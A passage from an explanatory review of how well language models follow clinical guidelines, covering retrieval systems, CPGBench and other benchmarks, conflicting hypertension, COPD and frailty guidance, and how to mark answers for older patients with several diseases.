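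That chatbot, however, searched a store of patients' questions paired with suitable replies, not a guideline. The researchers expanded the store from 315 pairs to 1,473 by having GPT-4 write variations. They then generated their 21 test questions from the same store, so a good search should nearly always have found a close match. A patient with a new problem would be a harder test. The study measures how well a chatbot reuses approved replies. That may be a sensible design for patients, but the result is only weak evidence of how well a chatbot follows guidelines.

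Aguzzi and colleagues also tried searching with BM25, which ranks passages by how often they contain the words of the question and gives more weight to rare words. BM25 suits questions that name a particular drug, because the exact name matters, while embeddings can match "water tablets" with "diuretics". A system could use both methods.

Earlier systems have had promising but mixed results. Kabak and colleagues report that Almanac, which searches guidelines and treatment information, gave more accurate answers than ChatGPT, particularly in cardiology. They also mention a system that answers questions from NICE's guidelines and could work with any other collection. The review *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* reports that specialists found answers from LiVersa, a retrieval system for liver disease, more accurate than those of some general chatbots but less comprehensive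 and less safe. Systems that fetch sources also had mixed results in Metzger and colleagues' hypertension test.

Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so it is among the models that gain most from retrieval. A hospital that added the same guideline to one of today's strongest models would probably see a smaller rise in accuracy than Kabak and colleagues measured on hypertension.

### Problems that remain with the guideline in hand

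A model given the guideline text does not have to rely on its memory of the guideline, which should make it less likely to invent an answer. Retrieval can also save doctors time. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, which covers German guidelines for diseases of the brain's blood vessels, notes that guidelines have grown so extensive that physicians struggle to find the part they need quickly, and that this is a major barrier to following them.

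A model adds material of its own even when it is given the right passage. In the February 2026 figures, the share of statements in an average answer that the retrieved text did not support ranged from 14% for dementia to 23% for COPD. A doctor who assumes that the whole answer comes from the guideline would therefore be wrong about roughly one statement in five. Some of the unsupported statements will have been correct and useful, since a model's training covers a good deal of medicine.

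Showing the source of each statement would let the doctor check it. Kabak and colleagues plan to add links to the relevant parts of the guideline and automatic updates when guidelines change. Until a system has both, its users depend on whoever maintains the document store to remove outdated editions. The hepatology review recommends testing whether such systems cover the right sources, cite them accurately and still perform well after a guideline is updated.

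Retrieval also doesn't determine how a passage applies to the patient. For the 85-year-old woman, a perfect search might return one passage that recommends lowering blood pressure and another that advises caution with drugs in people who fall. The model's answer would still have to balance the two, and a doctor would have to judge whether it did so well.

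## Does a model that knows a recommendation apply it in conversation?

Models recognise a guideline's advice more often than they give it. In CPGBench, a very large test of this, the gap ranged from 16 percentage points for GPT-5 to 58 for a small Llama model. The marking method probably exaggerates the gap, but newer models also score much lower on questions about what a particular patient needs than on questions about what a guideline recommends.

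### Two tasks from one conversation

Tan and colleagues built a test called CPGBench from 32,155 recommendations, which GPT-4o extracted from the guidelines of nine countries or regions and two international bodies. For each recommendation, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation between a patient and a doctor in which the doctor gives the recommended advice.

For example, in a conversation based on NICE's advice on aggression in dementia, a woman might say that her husband hits her when she undresses him, and the doctor might suggest checking whether he is in pain. The same text is then used for two tasks.

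- In the spotting task, the model reads the whole conversation, lists the guideline recommendations in it and names the guideline each came from.
- In the applying task, the conversation stops just before the doctor gives the advice, and the model writes the next reply. It gets no instruction to follow a guideline.

GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained the target recommendation, with no half marks.

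| Model | Spotted the recommendation | Named the right guideline | Applied the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B (medical) | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| Huatuo-o1 7B (medical) | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

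Tan and colleagues also had a model pick out 6,632 safety-critical recommendations, where a mistake or delay could cause severe harm or death within hours or days. The selection was deliberately broad, because they told the model to count any ambiguous recommendation as safety-critical. All eight models tested recognized these recommendations more often than those in the full set but applied them less often, by 1.3 to 5.1 percentage points. The larger models applied them almost as often as the full set. GPT-5 applied 61.3% of the safety-critical recommendations and Llama applied 16.7%.

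In every country and specialty, the models identified recommendations more often than they applied them. They applied recommendations most often in preventive medicine. In radiology and thoracic surgery, every model scored below 55%.

The paper gives no results for hypertension, COPD, dementia or sarcopenia, and its 24 specialties are too broad to isolate these conditions. Hypertension and COPD, for example, would mostly fall under internal medicine along with many other diseases. The source websites include NICE's but not the ESC's or GOLD's. The team has not released the conversations, because most medical bodies restrict redistribution, so other researchers cannot pick out the relevant ones. The team plans to release code for rebuilding the collection.

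### Spotting advice does not require knowing the guideline

Tan and colleagues treat the spotting score as a measure of what a model knows, and call the difference between the two scores a "know-do" gap. But a model can find the recommendation by summarising the doctor's advice in the text, even if the guideline was not in its training data. It also loses no marks for listing advice that no guideline contains, because the judge checks only for the target recommendation.

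The scores support this objection. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, spotted almost exactly as many recommendations as GPT-5, though it is unlikely to know as much medicine. GPT-4o did better than GPT-5. Tan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may have lost some of this ability as its developers improved others. GPT-5 may also just have written shorter lists.

A model can also apply a recommendation without knowing the guideline. GPT-4o sometimes gave advice that matched guidelines published after its release. Tan and colleagues inspected 20 such cases and found that some recommendations had carried over from earlier editions, such as annual flu vaccination. Others required little more than tact, such as gently encouraging a reluctant gambler to seek help.

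### A good question can score zero

A model gets only one reply in the applying task. If it asked the woman when the hitting began and whether her husband had been eating normally, a geriatrician might approve. The judge would probably record a failure, even though the model might have mentioned pain in its next reply.

Fifty-six clinicians in China checked a sample of 1,500 conversations, which partly answers this objection. They gave the shortened conversation full marks as a reasonable lead-up to the recommendation in more than 92% of cases. But they were judging whether the advice would fit there, and other replies could also be good.

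They were less satisfied with the complete conversations, only 44.3% of which were free of anomalies. Nearly all the rest had minor ones. Sometimes the simulated doctor had not explained the risks of a treatment, offered alternatives or collected enough information. When the doctor has asked too little, a careful model has more reason to ask a question before giving advice.

Other marking rules made the task easier. When a guideline advised against an action, a model could pass by not suggesting it. In a worked example in the judge's instructions, the guideline recommends peer support for people starting eye injections, and a reply counts as following this recommendation because it tells the patient that many people feel nervous at first. GPT-4o also received credit for mentioning immunotherapy in general when the guideline recommended one specific drug.

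### How the judge handled partial matches

Clinicians and medical postgraduates checked the judge's marking of the eight models' answers to 75 conversations, or 600 answers for each task. Cohen's kappa between judge and human was 0.84 for spotting, 0.70 for applying and 0.62 for guideline titles, which Tan and colleagues describe as substantial agreement. However, the human markers could also give half marks, and the kappa figures exclude the answers that received them, about two-fifths of the answers in both main tasks.

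| | Spotting | Applying |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: full match | 48–49% | 38–42% |
| Humans: partial match | 41% | 44% |
| Humans: no match | 10–11% | 15–19% |
| Judge: accepted | 81–82% | 57–61% |
| Partial matches the judge accepted | 80% | 43% |

(The ranges allow for the few outright disagreements between judge and human going either way.)

The judge accepted most partial matches in the spotting task but rejected most of them in the applying task, which by itself widened the gap between the two scores. On the judge's marks, the models were 20 to 25 points better at spotting than at applying, but on the human markers' full matches the difference was only 6 to 11 points. The models missed the recommendation entirely in fewer than one in five of these replies.

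This sample cannot be used to correct the main results, because the judge accepted a far higher share of replies in it than the average of 42% across the whole test. But it suggests that many of the recorded failures to apply a recommendation were incomplete answers. For the woman and her husband, an incomplete answer might suggest a medical check-up without mentioning pain. Whether that is good enough depends on how likely she is to ask a further question.

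### Advice with the wrong guideline's name on it

The models did worst at naming guidelines, and none reached 60% for any country or international body. Most did better with guidelines from the United Kingdom, the United States and WHO. Four models scored zero on guidelines from a small European society for digestive disorders. GPT-5 scored highest in most places but not on guidelines from mainland China, possibly because Chinese developers had trained their models on more of those guidelines.

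Attribution was marked strictly. The judge's instructions give the example of a guideline called "Colposcopy Quality Improvement (QI) Committee Guidelines for Delivery of Colposcopy Services". A model that answers "Colposcopy Quality Improvement Committee national guidelines" gets no credit, although a doctor could easily find the document from that name. Several guidelines can also make the same recommendation, so a model can be marked wrong for naming one that does contain it. The rate of useful attribution is therefore higher than the table suggests, but probably still low. Users should check any guideline that a model names from memory, even if the advice is sound.

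### Marking a reply on several points

Other tests give credit for several parts of a reply. AMEGA, an earlier test of guideline adherence, has 20 patient cases with 135 open questions and 1,337 weighted marking points. GPT-4 scored highest of 17 models, with 41.9 points out of 50. A recent medical graduate scored 25.8, but one graduate is a weak basis for comparison. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, which reused the cases, reports that the original researchers also improved the models' answers by asking the questions again. A model's first reply may therefore not show everything it knows.

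HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, is much larger. *Medmarks* (2026) describes 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 marking criteria written by 262 physicians. Tan and colleagues took the format of their applying task from it, but CPGBench marks each reply on one point, while HealthBench typically uses about 11. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains the calculation. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and the score for a conversation is

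score = Σ zⱼwⱼ / Σ (positive wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the number of points for criterion j, and zⱼ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a reply to the woman could earn 8 points for asking about pain and 4 for suggesting a calmer routine, and lose 6 for recommending an antipsychotic straight away. A reply that asks about pain but also recommends the drug straight away would score (8 − 6) / 12, or 0.17.

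A model can earn marks under this system by asking a useful question. But the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that models tested on HealthBench were unreliable at seeking missing context and handling emergencies, despite large gains in their average scores.

Models' overall scores are now high compared with doctors'. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than physicians by April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outperformed doctors on HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI test of clinical tasks, even when the doctors had unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* says that GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users received in May 2026, performs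 about as well on the company's health tests as its latest frontier models.

However, these results provide little evidence about guideline adherence, because HealthBench's criteria are based on what physicians wanted to see in a reply, whether or not a guideline recommends it.

### Newer models on guideline questions and on patients

Med Evidence Bench, from November 2026, combines the two approaches by linking its medical marking criteria to passages in guidelines and other medical sources. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at three levels. The benchmark measures knowledge more directly than CPGBench because its first-level questions are about what a guideline recommends.

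| Level | Number of items | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about a named guideline | 319 | 97.5–99.7% |
| Short cases with a clear question and all the facts needed | 852 | 29.2–65.8% |
| Real laboratory reports with the problem left unstated | 365 | 18.2–44.7% |

Case scores are the share of available points earned, and a reply with any safety-critical error scores zero. Even the weakest system answered 311 of the 319 guideline questions correctly, so ignorance of the guidelines is unlikely to explain most of the drop. The change from multiple choice to open answers probably explains some of it.

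On the laboratory reports, the systems usually identified the important findings, with an average score of 77%. They scored only 16.5% for matching the findings to the right evidence, but this required stating the rule and naming its source, and the prompts did not ask for sources. They scored higher for applying the rule (36.6%), so they often used guidance without naming it. They scored only 16.0% for recommending what to do next.

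The low scores are hard to interpret because no doctors took the test for comparison. All the material was in Chinese and based mainly on Chinese guidance, so advice that followed an equivalent international guideline may have earned no points. Longer answers also scored higher. When Zhao and colleagues told two models to write more or less, the score rose by about 6 points for every extra 1,000 characters.

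A Google test produced much higher scores. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, generated 3,200 cases from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that summarises evidence and guidelines for doctors. Without search or the reference text, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote a plan that fully matched the recommendations or was an acceptable alternative in 83.1% of cases. Fewer than 1% of its plans contained a major error, such as an unsafe dose. It did better on diagnosis and complications than on choosing tests and treatments.

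The marking probably explains much of the difference from the other two tests. A plan could earn full marks with an equivalent drug, while CPGBench checked for one recommendation. The model also had to write a management plan, which encourages it to cover everything. However, Gemini models wrote the cases and marked the answers, and only Gemini models took the full test. Physicians agreed with 89% of the judge's ratings on 200 cases, but the researchers had used those same cases to adjust the judge's instructions.

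Nine primary care doctors also wrote plans for these 200 cases, and only 50.5% of their plans fully met the standard. The share ranged from 30% for specialist cases to 61% for ordinary clinic cases. Bergamaschi and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to omissions and point out that doctors write short notes, put the most useful steps first and leave some tests for a later visit. A model can list every possible test without extra effort. A doctor or model that leaves a recommendation out of a plan may still know it.

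### When the model has to find out the facts

In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the guideline along with each case, so the models did not have to recall it. In one version of the test, the model read a complete vignette, while in the other it had to question a simulated patient, one question at a time, before deciding. GPT-5.2 helped create the 7,458 cases from 440 guidelines.

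| Correct final decisions | Complete vignette | Questioning the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 23.7% |
| Average fall, all 16 models | | 40.5 points |

Some of the fall in scores is unrelated to medicine, because GPT-5.4 completed only 74.8% of the conversations in the required format. If the others were scored as wrong, it reached the right decision in about 32% of those it completed, which is still only half its score on the vignettes. Claude completed over 99% in the required format, and its score still fell by 30 points.

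Chen and colleagues also measured whether a model followed the guideline's steps in order. A judge model scores how well each of the model's steps matches each step in the guideline, from 0 to 1. Software then finds the best way to line up the two sequences without changing their order, and averages the mismatches:

PCC = (1/K) Σ (1 − cₖ)

PCC stands for pathway consistency cost, K is the number of matched pairs and cₖ is the score for each pair. Suppose a guideline says to confirm a high reading, assess the patient's risk and then try lifestyle changes, and a model leaves out the second step. The first and third steps match perfectly and score 0, but the second has to pair with something unrelated and scores 1, so the PCC is (0 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 33%.

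On the vignettes, GPT-5.4 had the lowest cost, at 28.4%, but Qwen3-235B made more correct decisions (75.8%) despite a cost of 41.2%. A model can therefore reach the guideline's decision by another route. When the models questioned patients, the average cost rose by 27 points. Some of that increase may be harmless, because a good doctor often asks questions in a different order from the guideline, but question order cannot explain why so many final decisions were wrong.

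A model could instead suggest questions and leave the doctor to ask them. Ji, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Dialogue to Question Generation for Evidence-based Medical Guideline Agent Development*, using Gemini 2.5 on transcripts of 80 real consultations. After six physicians reviewed the results, the researchers concluded that general-purpose models could produce useful guideline-based questions but were not yet fully reliable.

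## What counts as correct when guidelines disagree, change or conflict in one patient?

A clinic blood pressure of 135/85 is stage 1 hypertension under the American guideline, elevated blood pressure under the European one and not hypertension under the English one. The same answer can therefore be marked correct on a test based on one guideline and wrong on a test based on another. The right answer can also change when a guideline is updated, and there may be more than one right answer for a frail patient with several diseases.

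### One reading under three guidelines

The American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and other US societies replaced their 2017 hypertension guideline in 2025. *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline-at-a-Glance* (Gulati, Moore and Cibotti-Sun, 2025) compares the new edition with the old one and with the European Society of Cardiology's guideline. Doctors in England follow NICE's *Hypertension in adults* (2019), which NICE has since amended several times.

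Suppose two people have an average clinic blood pressure of 135/85. One is 50 and has a low risk of heart attack and stroke, and the other is 65 and has type 2 diabetes.

| | ESC (2024) | United States (2025) | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Elevated blood pressure | Stage 1 hypertension | Not hypertension |
| Low-risk 50-year-old | Lifestyle changes | Lifestyle changes, then drugs if still 130/80 or more after three to six months | Advice on healthy living and repeat checks |
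| 65-year-old with diabetes | Lifestyle changes, then drugs if still 130/80 or more after three months | Lifestyle changes and drugs from the start | Advice on healthy living and a yearly check |
| Usual target on drugs, under 80 | 120–129/70–79 | Below 130/80 | Below 140/90 |

If the 50-year-old's blood pressure has not changed after six months of diet and exercise, a doctor following the American guideline would prescribe drugs, but one following the English guideline would not. McEvoy and colleagues make no formal recommendation for this person, but suggest a doctor might discuss drugs after 6 to 12 months.

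This disagreement is partly about values. McEvoy and colleagues kept the threshold for hypertension at 140/90 partly because a lower one would label most adults as having a disease. They also accept that interpreting trials is somewhat subjective and that no way of classifying blood pressure is perfect.

The guidelines also differ on what counts as a high ten-year risk. The American threshold is 7.5% on the PREVENT calculator, while the ESC's is 10% on SCORE2. The two percentages are not interchangeable, so a vignette that gives only "ten-year risk 8%" doesn't provide enough information to determine the correct answer.

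American and British guidelines nearly contradict each other on salt substitutes that contain potassium. The American panel considers them useful for adults in general, except those who have kidney disease or take drugs that make the body retain potassium. NICE tells doctors that older people should not use them. A yes/no question about whether a healthy 75-year-old should use them could therefore have opposite answers under the two guidelines.

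### When the question names no guideline

Patients rarely mention a guideline. A sensible reply to the 50-year-old would begin with the advice common to all three guidelines: improve diet and exercise, and have the pressure checked again. (NICE has recommended this for people with raised pressure but no diagnosis only since February 2026.) The reply could then explain that the decision on drugs depends on overall risk and on where the person lives, or ask which country that is. A patient in Leeds does not need an explanation of the American categories unless the difference would change the treatment.

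The worst reply would mix the guidelines. A model might use the American label, "hypertension", and then apply the European rule that people with hypertension should start drugs promptly whatever their risk. The low-risk 50-year-old would get tablets at once, which none of the three guidelines recommends. A marker who checked each half of the answer separately would think both were correct.

A tester therefore has to decide what the question is meant to measure. A question that names the guideline tests whether the model knows it. One that gives only the patient's country tests whether the model can choose the right guideline, and one that gives neither shows which guideline the model follows by default. A fair answer key for this last type would accept any answer that is consistent throughout with one current guideline. The same rule would work for sarcopenia, which has rival definitions.

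### When a new edition changes the answer

The 2025 American guideline kept the 2017 diagnostic thresholds of 130/80 mmHg for hypertension and 140/90 mmHg for stage 2, according to MDLinx's *Operationalizing the 2025 AHA/ACC hypertension guideline* (2026). A model using only the 2017 edition would therefore classify every patient correctly but give some of them outdated treatment advice.

| Question | Earlier edition | Later edition |
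|---|---|---|
| Does the US guideline recommend drugs for a low-risk adult still at 135/85 after six months of lifestyle changes? | No (2017) | Yes (2025) |
| How much alcohol may a man with hypertension drink? | At most two drinks a day (2017) | Ideally none, otherwise at most two a day (2025) |
| Which GOLD group is a COPD patient with mild symptoms and one moderate flare-up in? | A (2025) | E (2026) |

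The first answer reverses. The COPD answer changes both the letter and the patient's first treatment. The alcohol answer changes only in emphasis, so a marker might accept the old version. The PREVENT risk calculator also replaced the older Pooled Cohort Equation, according to ACC (2025), a summary from the American College of Cardiology.

An overall score is poor at detecting outdated knowledge because most recommendations stay the same between editions. If five answers in a 75-question test have changed, a model that has learned only the old edition can still get 70 right, or 93%. A tester could report the changed questions separately and ask each one twice, once about the old edition and once about the current one. A model that gives the old answer both times probably hasn't learned the new edition. One that gets both right but gives the old answer when no edition is named has learned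 the new edition but doesn't use it by default.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on medical questions where the evidence had changed, and found that all eight relied on outdated knowledge. The questions came from systematic reviews, so the result does not show how often models repeat old guidelines. Böyük and colleagues' accuracy scores do not show this either, because they do not separate outdated targets from other errors.

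Answer keys go out of date too. Al-waqeerah and colleagues' COPD test used the superseded 2025 report, so a system that used the newer grouping could have lost marks. When NICE added its advice on healthy living in February 2026, it numbered the new recommendation 1.2.11, which had been the number of the yearly check for people with diabetes. Even this small amendment means that an older answer key citing 1.2.11 now points to the wrong advice. Testers should record the guideline's edition and date, and keep the wording of each recommendation they use.

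### Following every guideline at once

In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases* (JAMA, 2005), Boyd, Darer and colleagues applied the guideline for each disease to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, COPD, type 2 diabetes, osteoporosis and osteoarthritis. She would have needed 12 medicines, costing $406 a month, and a complicated programme of diet, exercise and monitoring. Some of the treatments could have interacted with each other or made another of her diseases worse. Most of the guidelines the researchers examined did not discuss how to adapt the advice for older people with several diseases.

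A model that listed all 12 medicines would score perfectly on five separate tests. NICE now has *Recommendations* on multimorbidity, which warn doctors that the evidence behind single-disease guidance often comes from people who have no other long-term condition and take fewer medicines. NICE advises doctors to consider a more tailored approach for anyone on 10 to 14 regular medicines, and to use one for anyone on 15 or more. Following the single-disease guidelines would be enough to put Boyd's patient in the first group.

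The tailored approach starts with how the diseases and treatments affect the person's daily life and what the person wants. The doctor then reviews each treatment and considers whether to stop it. Preventive drugs need closer review, because frailty or a short life expectancy leaves less time to benefit. NICE adds that another preventive drug may also make less difference when someone already takes several.

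Diabetes, hypertension and angina are relatively easy to manage together because they call for closely related treatment, and advice on one often suits the others. Hypertension, COPD, dementia and sarcopenia have much less in common.

### An 82-year-old woman with all four conditions

Suppose a woman of 82 has hypertension, COPD, mild Alzheimer's disease and sarcopenia, and has fallen twice this year. She lives at home with her husband and needs his help to wash and dress, which puts her at about 6 on the Clinical Frailty Scale (1 is very fit, 9 is terminally ill). Her systolic pressure averages 146 on two drugs and does not drop when she stands.

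The British Geriatrics Society's short guide *Pragmatic prescribing to reduce harm for older people* (2025) offers guidance for people like her. Frailty is common enough to matter in any test on older patients. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Prescribing guidance for older people with frailty* reports that it affects more than one in ten people over 65 living in the community, and over half of adults in hospitals or care homes.

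| Guidance | Systolic target | What a reading of 146 suggests |
|---|---|---|
| United States (2025) | Below 130 | More treatment |
| ESC, if she were not frail | 120–129 | More treatment |
| ESC, moderate to severe frailty | A looser target, such as below 140, may be considered | A decision with the patient, perhaps slightly more treatment |
| NICE, aged 80 or over | Below 150, with clinical judgement for frailty | No change |
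| BGS, moderate frailty | 140–160 | No change |
| BGS, severe frailty | None | Reducing or stopping the drugs |

The American guideline allows for other considerations in people who need institutional care or have a limited life expectancy, but neither clearly applies to her. The spread in the table is typical. McEvoy and colleagues cite a comparison of 34 hypertension guidelines in which 18 set a systolic goal of 150 for frailer or older patients, while four set it below 130 or below 120.

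BGS reports that NICE has confirmed the guide is consistent with NICE guidelines, although a systolic reading of 155 would meet the BGS target and miss NICE's. The two are compatible only because NICE tells doctors to use their judgement when treating frail patients. If an answer key included NICE's number without that instruction, a geriatrician who accepted a reading of 155 would be marked wrong.

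The evidence doesn't clearly show that her falls are a reason to treat her blood pressure gently. McEvoy and colleagues cite a review of 58 trials with 280,638 participants, which found no increase in falls among people taking blood pressure drugs, but more fainting, low blood pressure and sudden kidney injury. The trials left out very frail people, who are more prone to side effects. BGS lists falls and fractures among the possible harms of treatment.

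The benefit for her is also uncertain. BGS cites a review of trials in people over 80 in which treatment reduced the risk of cardiovascular illness or death by 2.9 percentage points over an average of 2.2 years. The number of people a doctor would have to treat for one to benefit is

NNT = 1 / 0.029 ≈ 35

over 2.2 years, or about 77 for a single year. The largest of those trials excluded people with dementia, so this woman could not have joined it.

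The two groups of experts disagree most about studies that follow patients without assigning their treatment. BGS relies partly on an analysis of general practice records in which people over 75 were least likely to die if their systolic pressure was 140 to 160. In the same analysis, people with moderate or severe frailty who took blood pressure drugs lived no longer than those who did not. McEvoy and colleagues consider such findings an unreliable guide to treatment because serious illness can itself lower blood pressure, so a low reading may be a sign that someone is dying even if the drugs did no harm. The objection is fair, but trials that included hardly any very frail people cannot settle the matter either. Leaving her treatment unchanged seems the most defensible choice, though a doctor who reduced it after two falls would also have good reasons.

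**Dementia drugs and her lungs.** Donepezil, an option for her mild Alzheimer's disease, raises levels of acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that supports memory but also narrows the airways. Its UK product information therefore advises caution in people with a history of asthma or obstructive lung disease but does not rule it out, so a good answer could be to try donepezil and watch her breathing. Donepezil and beta-blockers can both slow the heart, and McEvoy and colleagues advise against beta-blockers in frail patients unless there is a compelling reason. A model that dealt with her dementia and blood pressure separately could easily recommend donepezil and a beta-blocker together.

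**Inhalers and her memory.** BGS advises doctors to minimise anticholinergic drugs, which block acetylcholine, in people with cognitive impairment. Long exposure to a strong one, or to several weaker ones, is associated with double the risk of dementia, although this does not prove that the drugs cause it. A LAMA, one of the main inhaled drugs for COPD, is also anticholinergic. But BGS's examples are bladder drugs, amitriptyline and other medicines that act throughout the body, whereas an inhaler delivers a small dose mostly to the lungs. If she also took an anticholinergic bladder drug, a good answer would suggest reconsidering that drug and keeping the inhaler. A model that matched on the word "anticholinergic" might recommend stopping the inhaler instead.

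**Steroids and her muscles.** GOLD recommends a short course of steroid tablets for many COPD flare-ups, but repeated courses can weaken muscle. *Corticosteroids Contribute to Muscle Weakness in Chronic Airflow Obstruction* (Decramer et al., 1994) found weaker muscles in patients who had taken more steroids over the previous six months. Sicker patients need more steroids, so the drugs may not explain all of the weakness. Withholding steroids during a bad flare-up would be dangerous. The better answer is to keep the course short, rebuild strength afterwards and prevent the next flare-up. BGS also lists sarcopenia as a possible harm of cholesterol drugs, so if she takes a statin only to prevent a first heart attack, stopping it could be considered.

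Exercise is the main treatment for her sarcopenia and the one the guidelines agree on most. McEvoy and colleagues suggest supervised strength and balance training for frail patients with high blood pressure. A model that worked through four lists of drugs might mention exercise last.

### Marking a case with several good answers

*ROAD2H* (Domínguez, Prociuk and colleagues, 2023) is a computer system that handles conflicting advice for COPD patients who also have heart or kidney disease. It uses written rules and no language model. The software stores each recommendation as an action and its expected effect, such as "give this inhaler" and "risk of an irregular heartbeat rises". It then finds recommendations that conflict and sorts them into separate care plans, each free of conflicts and with an explanation. For a patient with mild COPD and heart disease, one plan might include a type of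 inhaler that could disturb the heart rhythm, while another uses a different type.

Five lung specialists reviewed the system's output for 20 invented patients and agreed with one of the proposed plans 98% of the time. The cases covered only COPD with heart or kidney disease, and the test used GOLD's 2017 guideline.

A tester could mark language models in a similar way, by listing acceptable plans for the 82-year-old before seeing any answers. The tester should also list unacceptable actions, such as stopping all her inhalers or adding a third blood pressure drug without checking her standing blood pressure.

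Another method lets a panel of doctors set the marks. Medical schools already do this in script concordance tests, where an answer earns credit according to how many experts chose it:

credit = votes for the answer / votes for the most popular answer

If six of ten geriatricians would leave the woman's blood pressure drugs alone, three would reduce them and one would add another, those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17. The scores therefore reflect disagreement among doctors. But a panel in London would probably vote differently from one in Boston, so the choice of experts can reintroduce the national differences.

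A checklist can also include points for recognising the conflict. These might cover checking her standing blood pressure, noting that frailty changes the target, recognising that donepezil may affect her lungs, and asking what she and her husband want. The final decision would earn separate points, because otherwise a model could score well by describing every difficulty without helping the doctor choose.

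Lists of risky drugs offer a narrower and more objective test. NICE suggests that doctors consider using STOPP/START, which flags medicines that may be unsafe for an older person and useful ones that are missing. In the United States, the Beers criteria also flag potentially unsafe medicines. Socrates and colleagues' test of deprescribing is a test of this kind. A flag is a reason to discuss a drug, but it does not establish that this woman should stop taking it, how quickly, or in what order if there are several.

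Kabak and colleagues' system uses a merged guideline that resolves many conflicts before the model uses it. But the published scores cover one condition at a time, so they do not show how well the system would handle a patient with all four.

### Can a test be too forgiving?

Critics of flexible marking can point out that almost any answer will pass if departures from the guideline are acceptable. For example, a model could pass with advice to individualise treatment and talk to a doctor, which is unhelpful because it applies to every patient.

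The ROAD2H result illustrates the problem. Agreement with one of several plans is easier to achieve than agreement with a single plan. If a specialist had a 60% chance of accepting any one plan, and judged each plan independently, the chance of accepting at least one of k plans would be

P = 1 − (1 − 0.6)ᵏ

which is 60% for one plan and 94% for three. Real judgements are not independent, so the rise would be smaller, but a figure of 98% means little without the number of plans on offer.

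Accepting more answers also helps a model that guesses. If three of five options are acceptable, random guessing scores 60%. A tester can correct for this with the same formula as Cohen's kappa. A raw score of 80% then becomes (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.50. With only one acceptable option in five, the same raw score becomes 0.75.

A stronger safeguard is to require the model to give a reason based on the patient, then change the fact behind that reason. Suppose the 82-year-old still has a systolic pressure of 146 on two drugs, but walks three miles a day, has never fallen and has no disease except hypertension. The ESC guideline by McEvoy and colleagues recommends treating people under 85 who are not moderately or severely frail in the same way as younger adults, so she should now have more treatment if she tolerates it. A model that recommends leaving the drugs unchanged in both versions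 of the case has not adapted its advice to frailty. It may simply be cautious with anyone over 80, which could leave fit older people at avoidable risk of a stroke.

The test would be considerably harder to pass by accident if a model got credit only for getting both women right. It would also catch a model that makes the opposite mistake of pushing every patient towards 120. The tester would still have to name the guideline, because neither woman needs more treatment under NICE's target of below 150.

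## Do high guideline scores mean better care for patients?

A model that scores well against a guideline improves care only under certain conditions:

- its advice must also match the guideline for real patients
- a doctor or patient must act on the advice
- following the guideline must make those patients healthier.

There is some evidence for each condition, but no published trial appears to have tested the whole sequence in older people with hypertension, COPD, dementia or sarcopenia. In a large randomised trial in Kenya, clinicians who had a model's help wrote better treatment plans, but their patients did not have significantly fewer treatment failures.

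### One hundred real patients with high blood pressure

Most tests of treatment advice use exam questions or invented patients. Miklitz and colleagues used real clinic records, but only to apply fixed criteria for lecanemab. *Retrospective comparison of ChatGPT-4 treatment recommendations with real-world physician management* (Gürses, Tezcan and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary prescribing. It used records from a hospital in Konya, Türkiye, for 100 patients aged 18 to 65 with newly diagnosed hypertension. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4 each patient's blood pressure readings, blood results and other conditions, and asked it to choose one drug or a pair in line with major guidelines. They then compared its choice with the cardiologist's prescription.

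ChatGPT-4 and the doctors chose the same type of treatment for 80 patients. Guidelines recommend one of four drug pairs as the preferred first treatment. ChatGPT-4 chose one of these pairs for 74 patients, and the doctors did so for 67. A month later, blood pressure was below 140/90 in 72.5% of the patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT-4's choice and in 40% of the others.

This does not show that the model's advice, which the doctors never saw, would have helped. The 80 matching patients were already taking what the model recommended, so the advice would have changed nothing for them. Nobody knows how the other 20 would have done on the model's choice. The 80 may also have been easier to treat than the other 20. Gürses and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the groups' health at the start or measure whether patients took their tablets.

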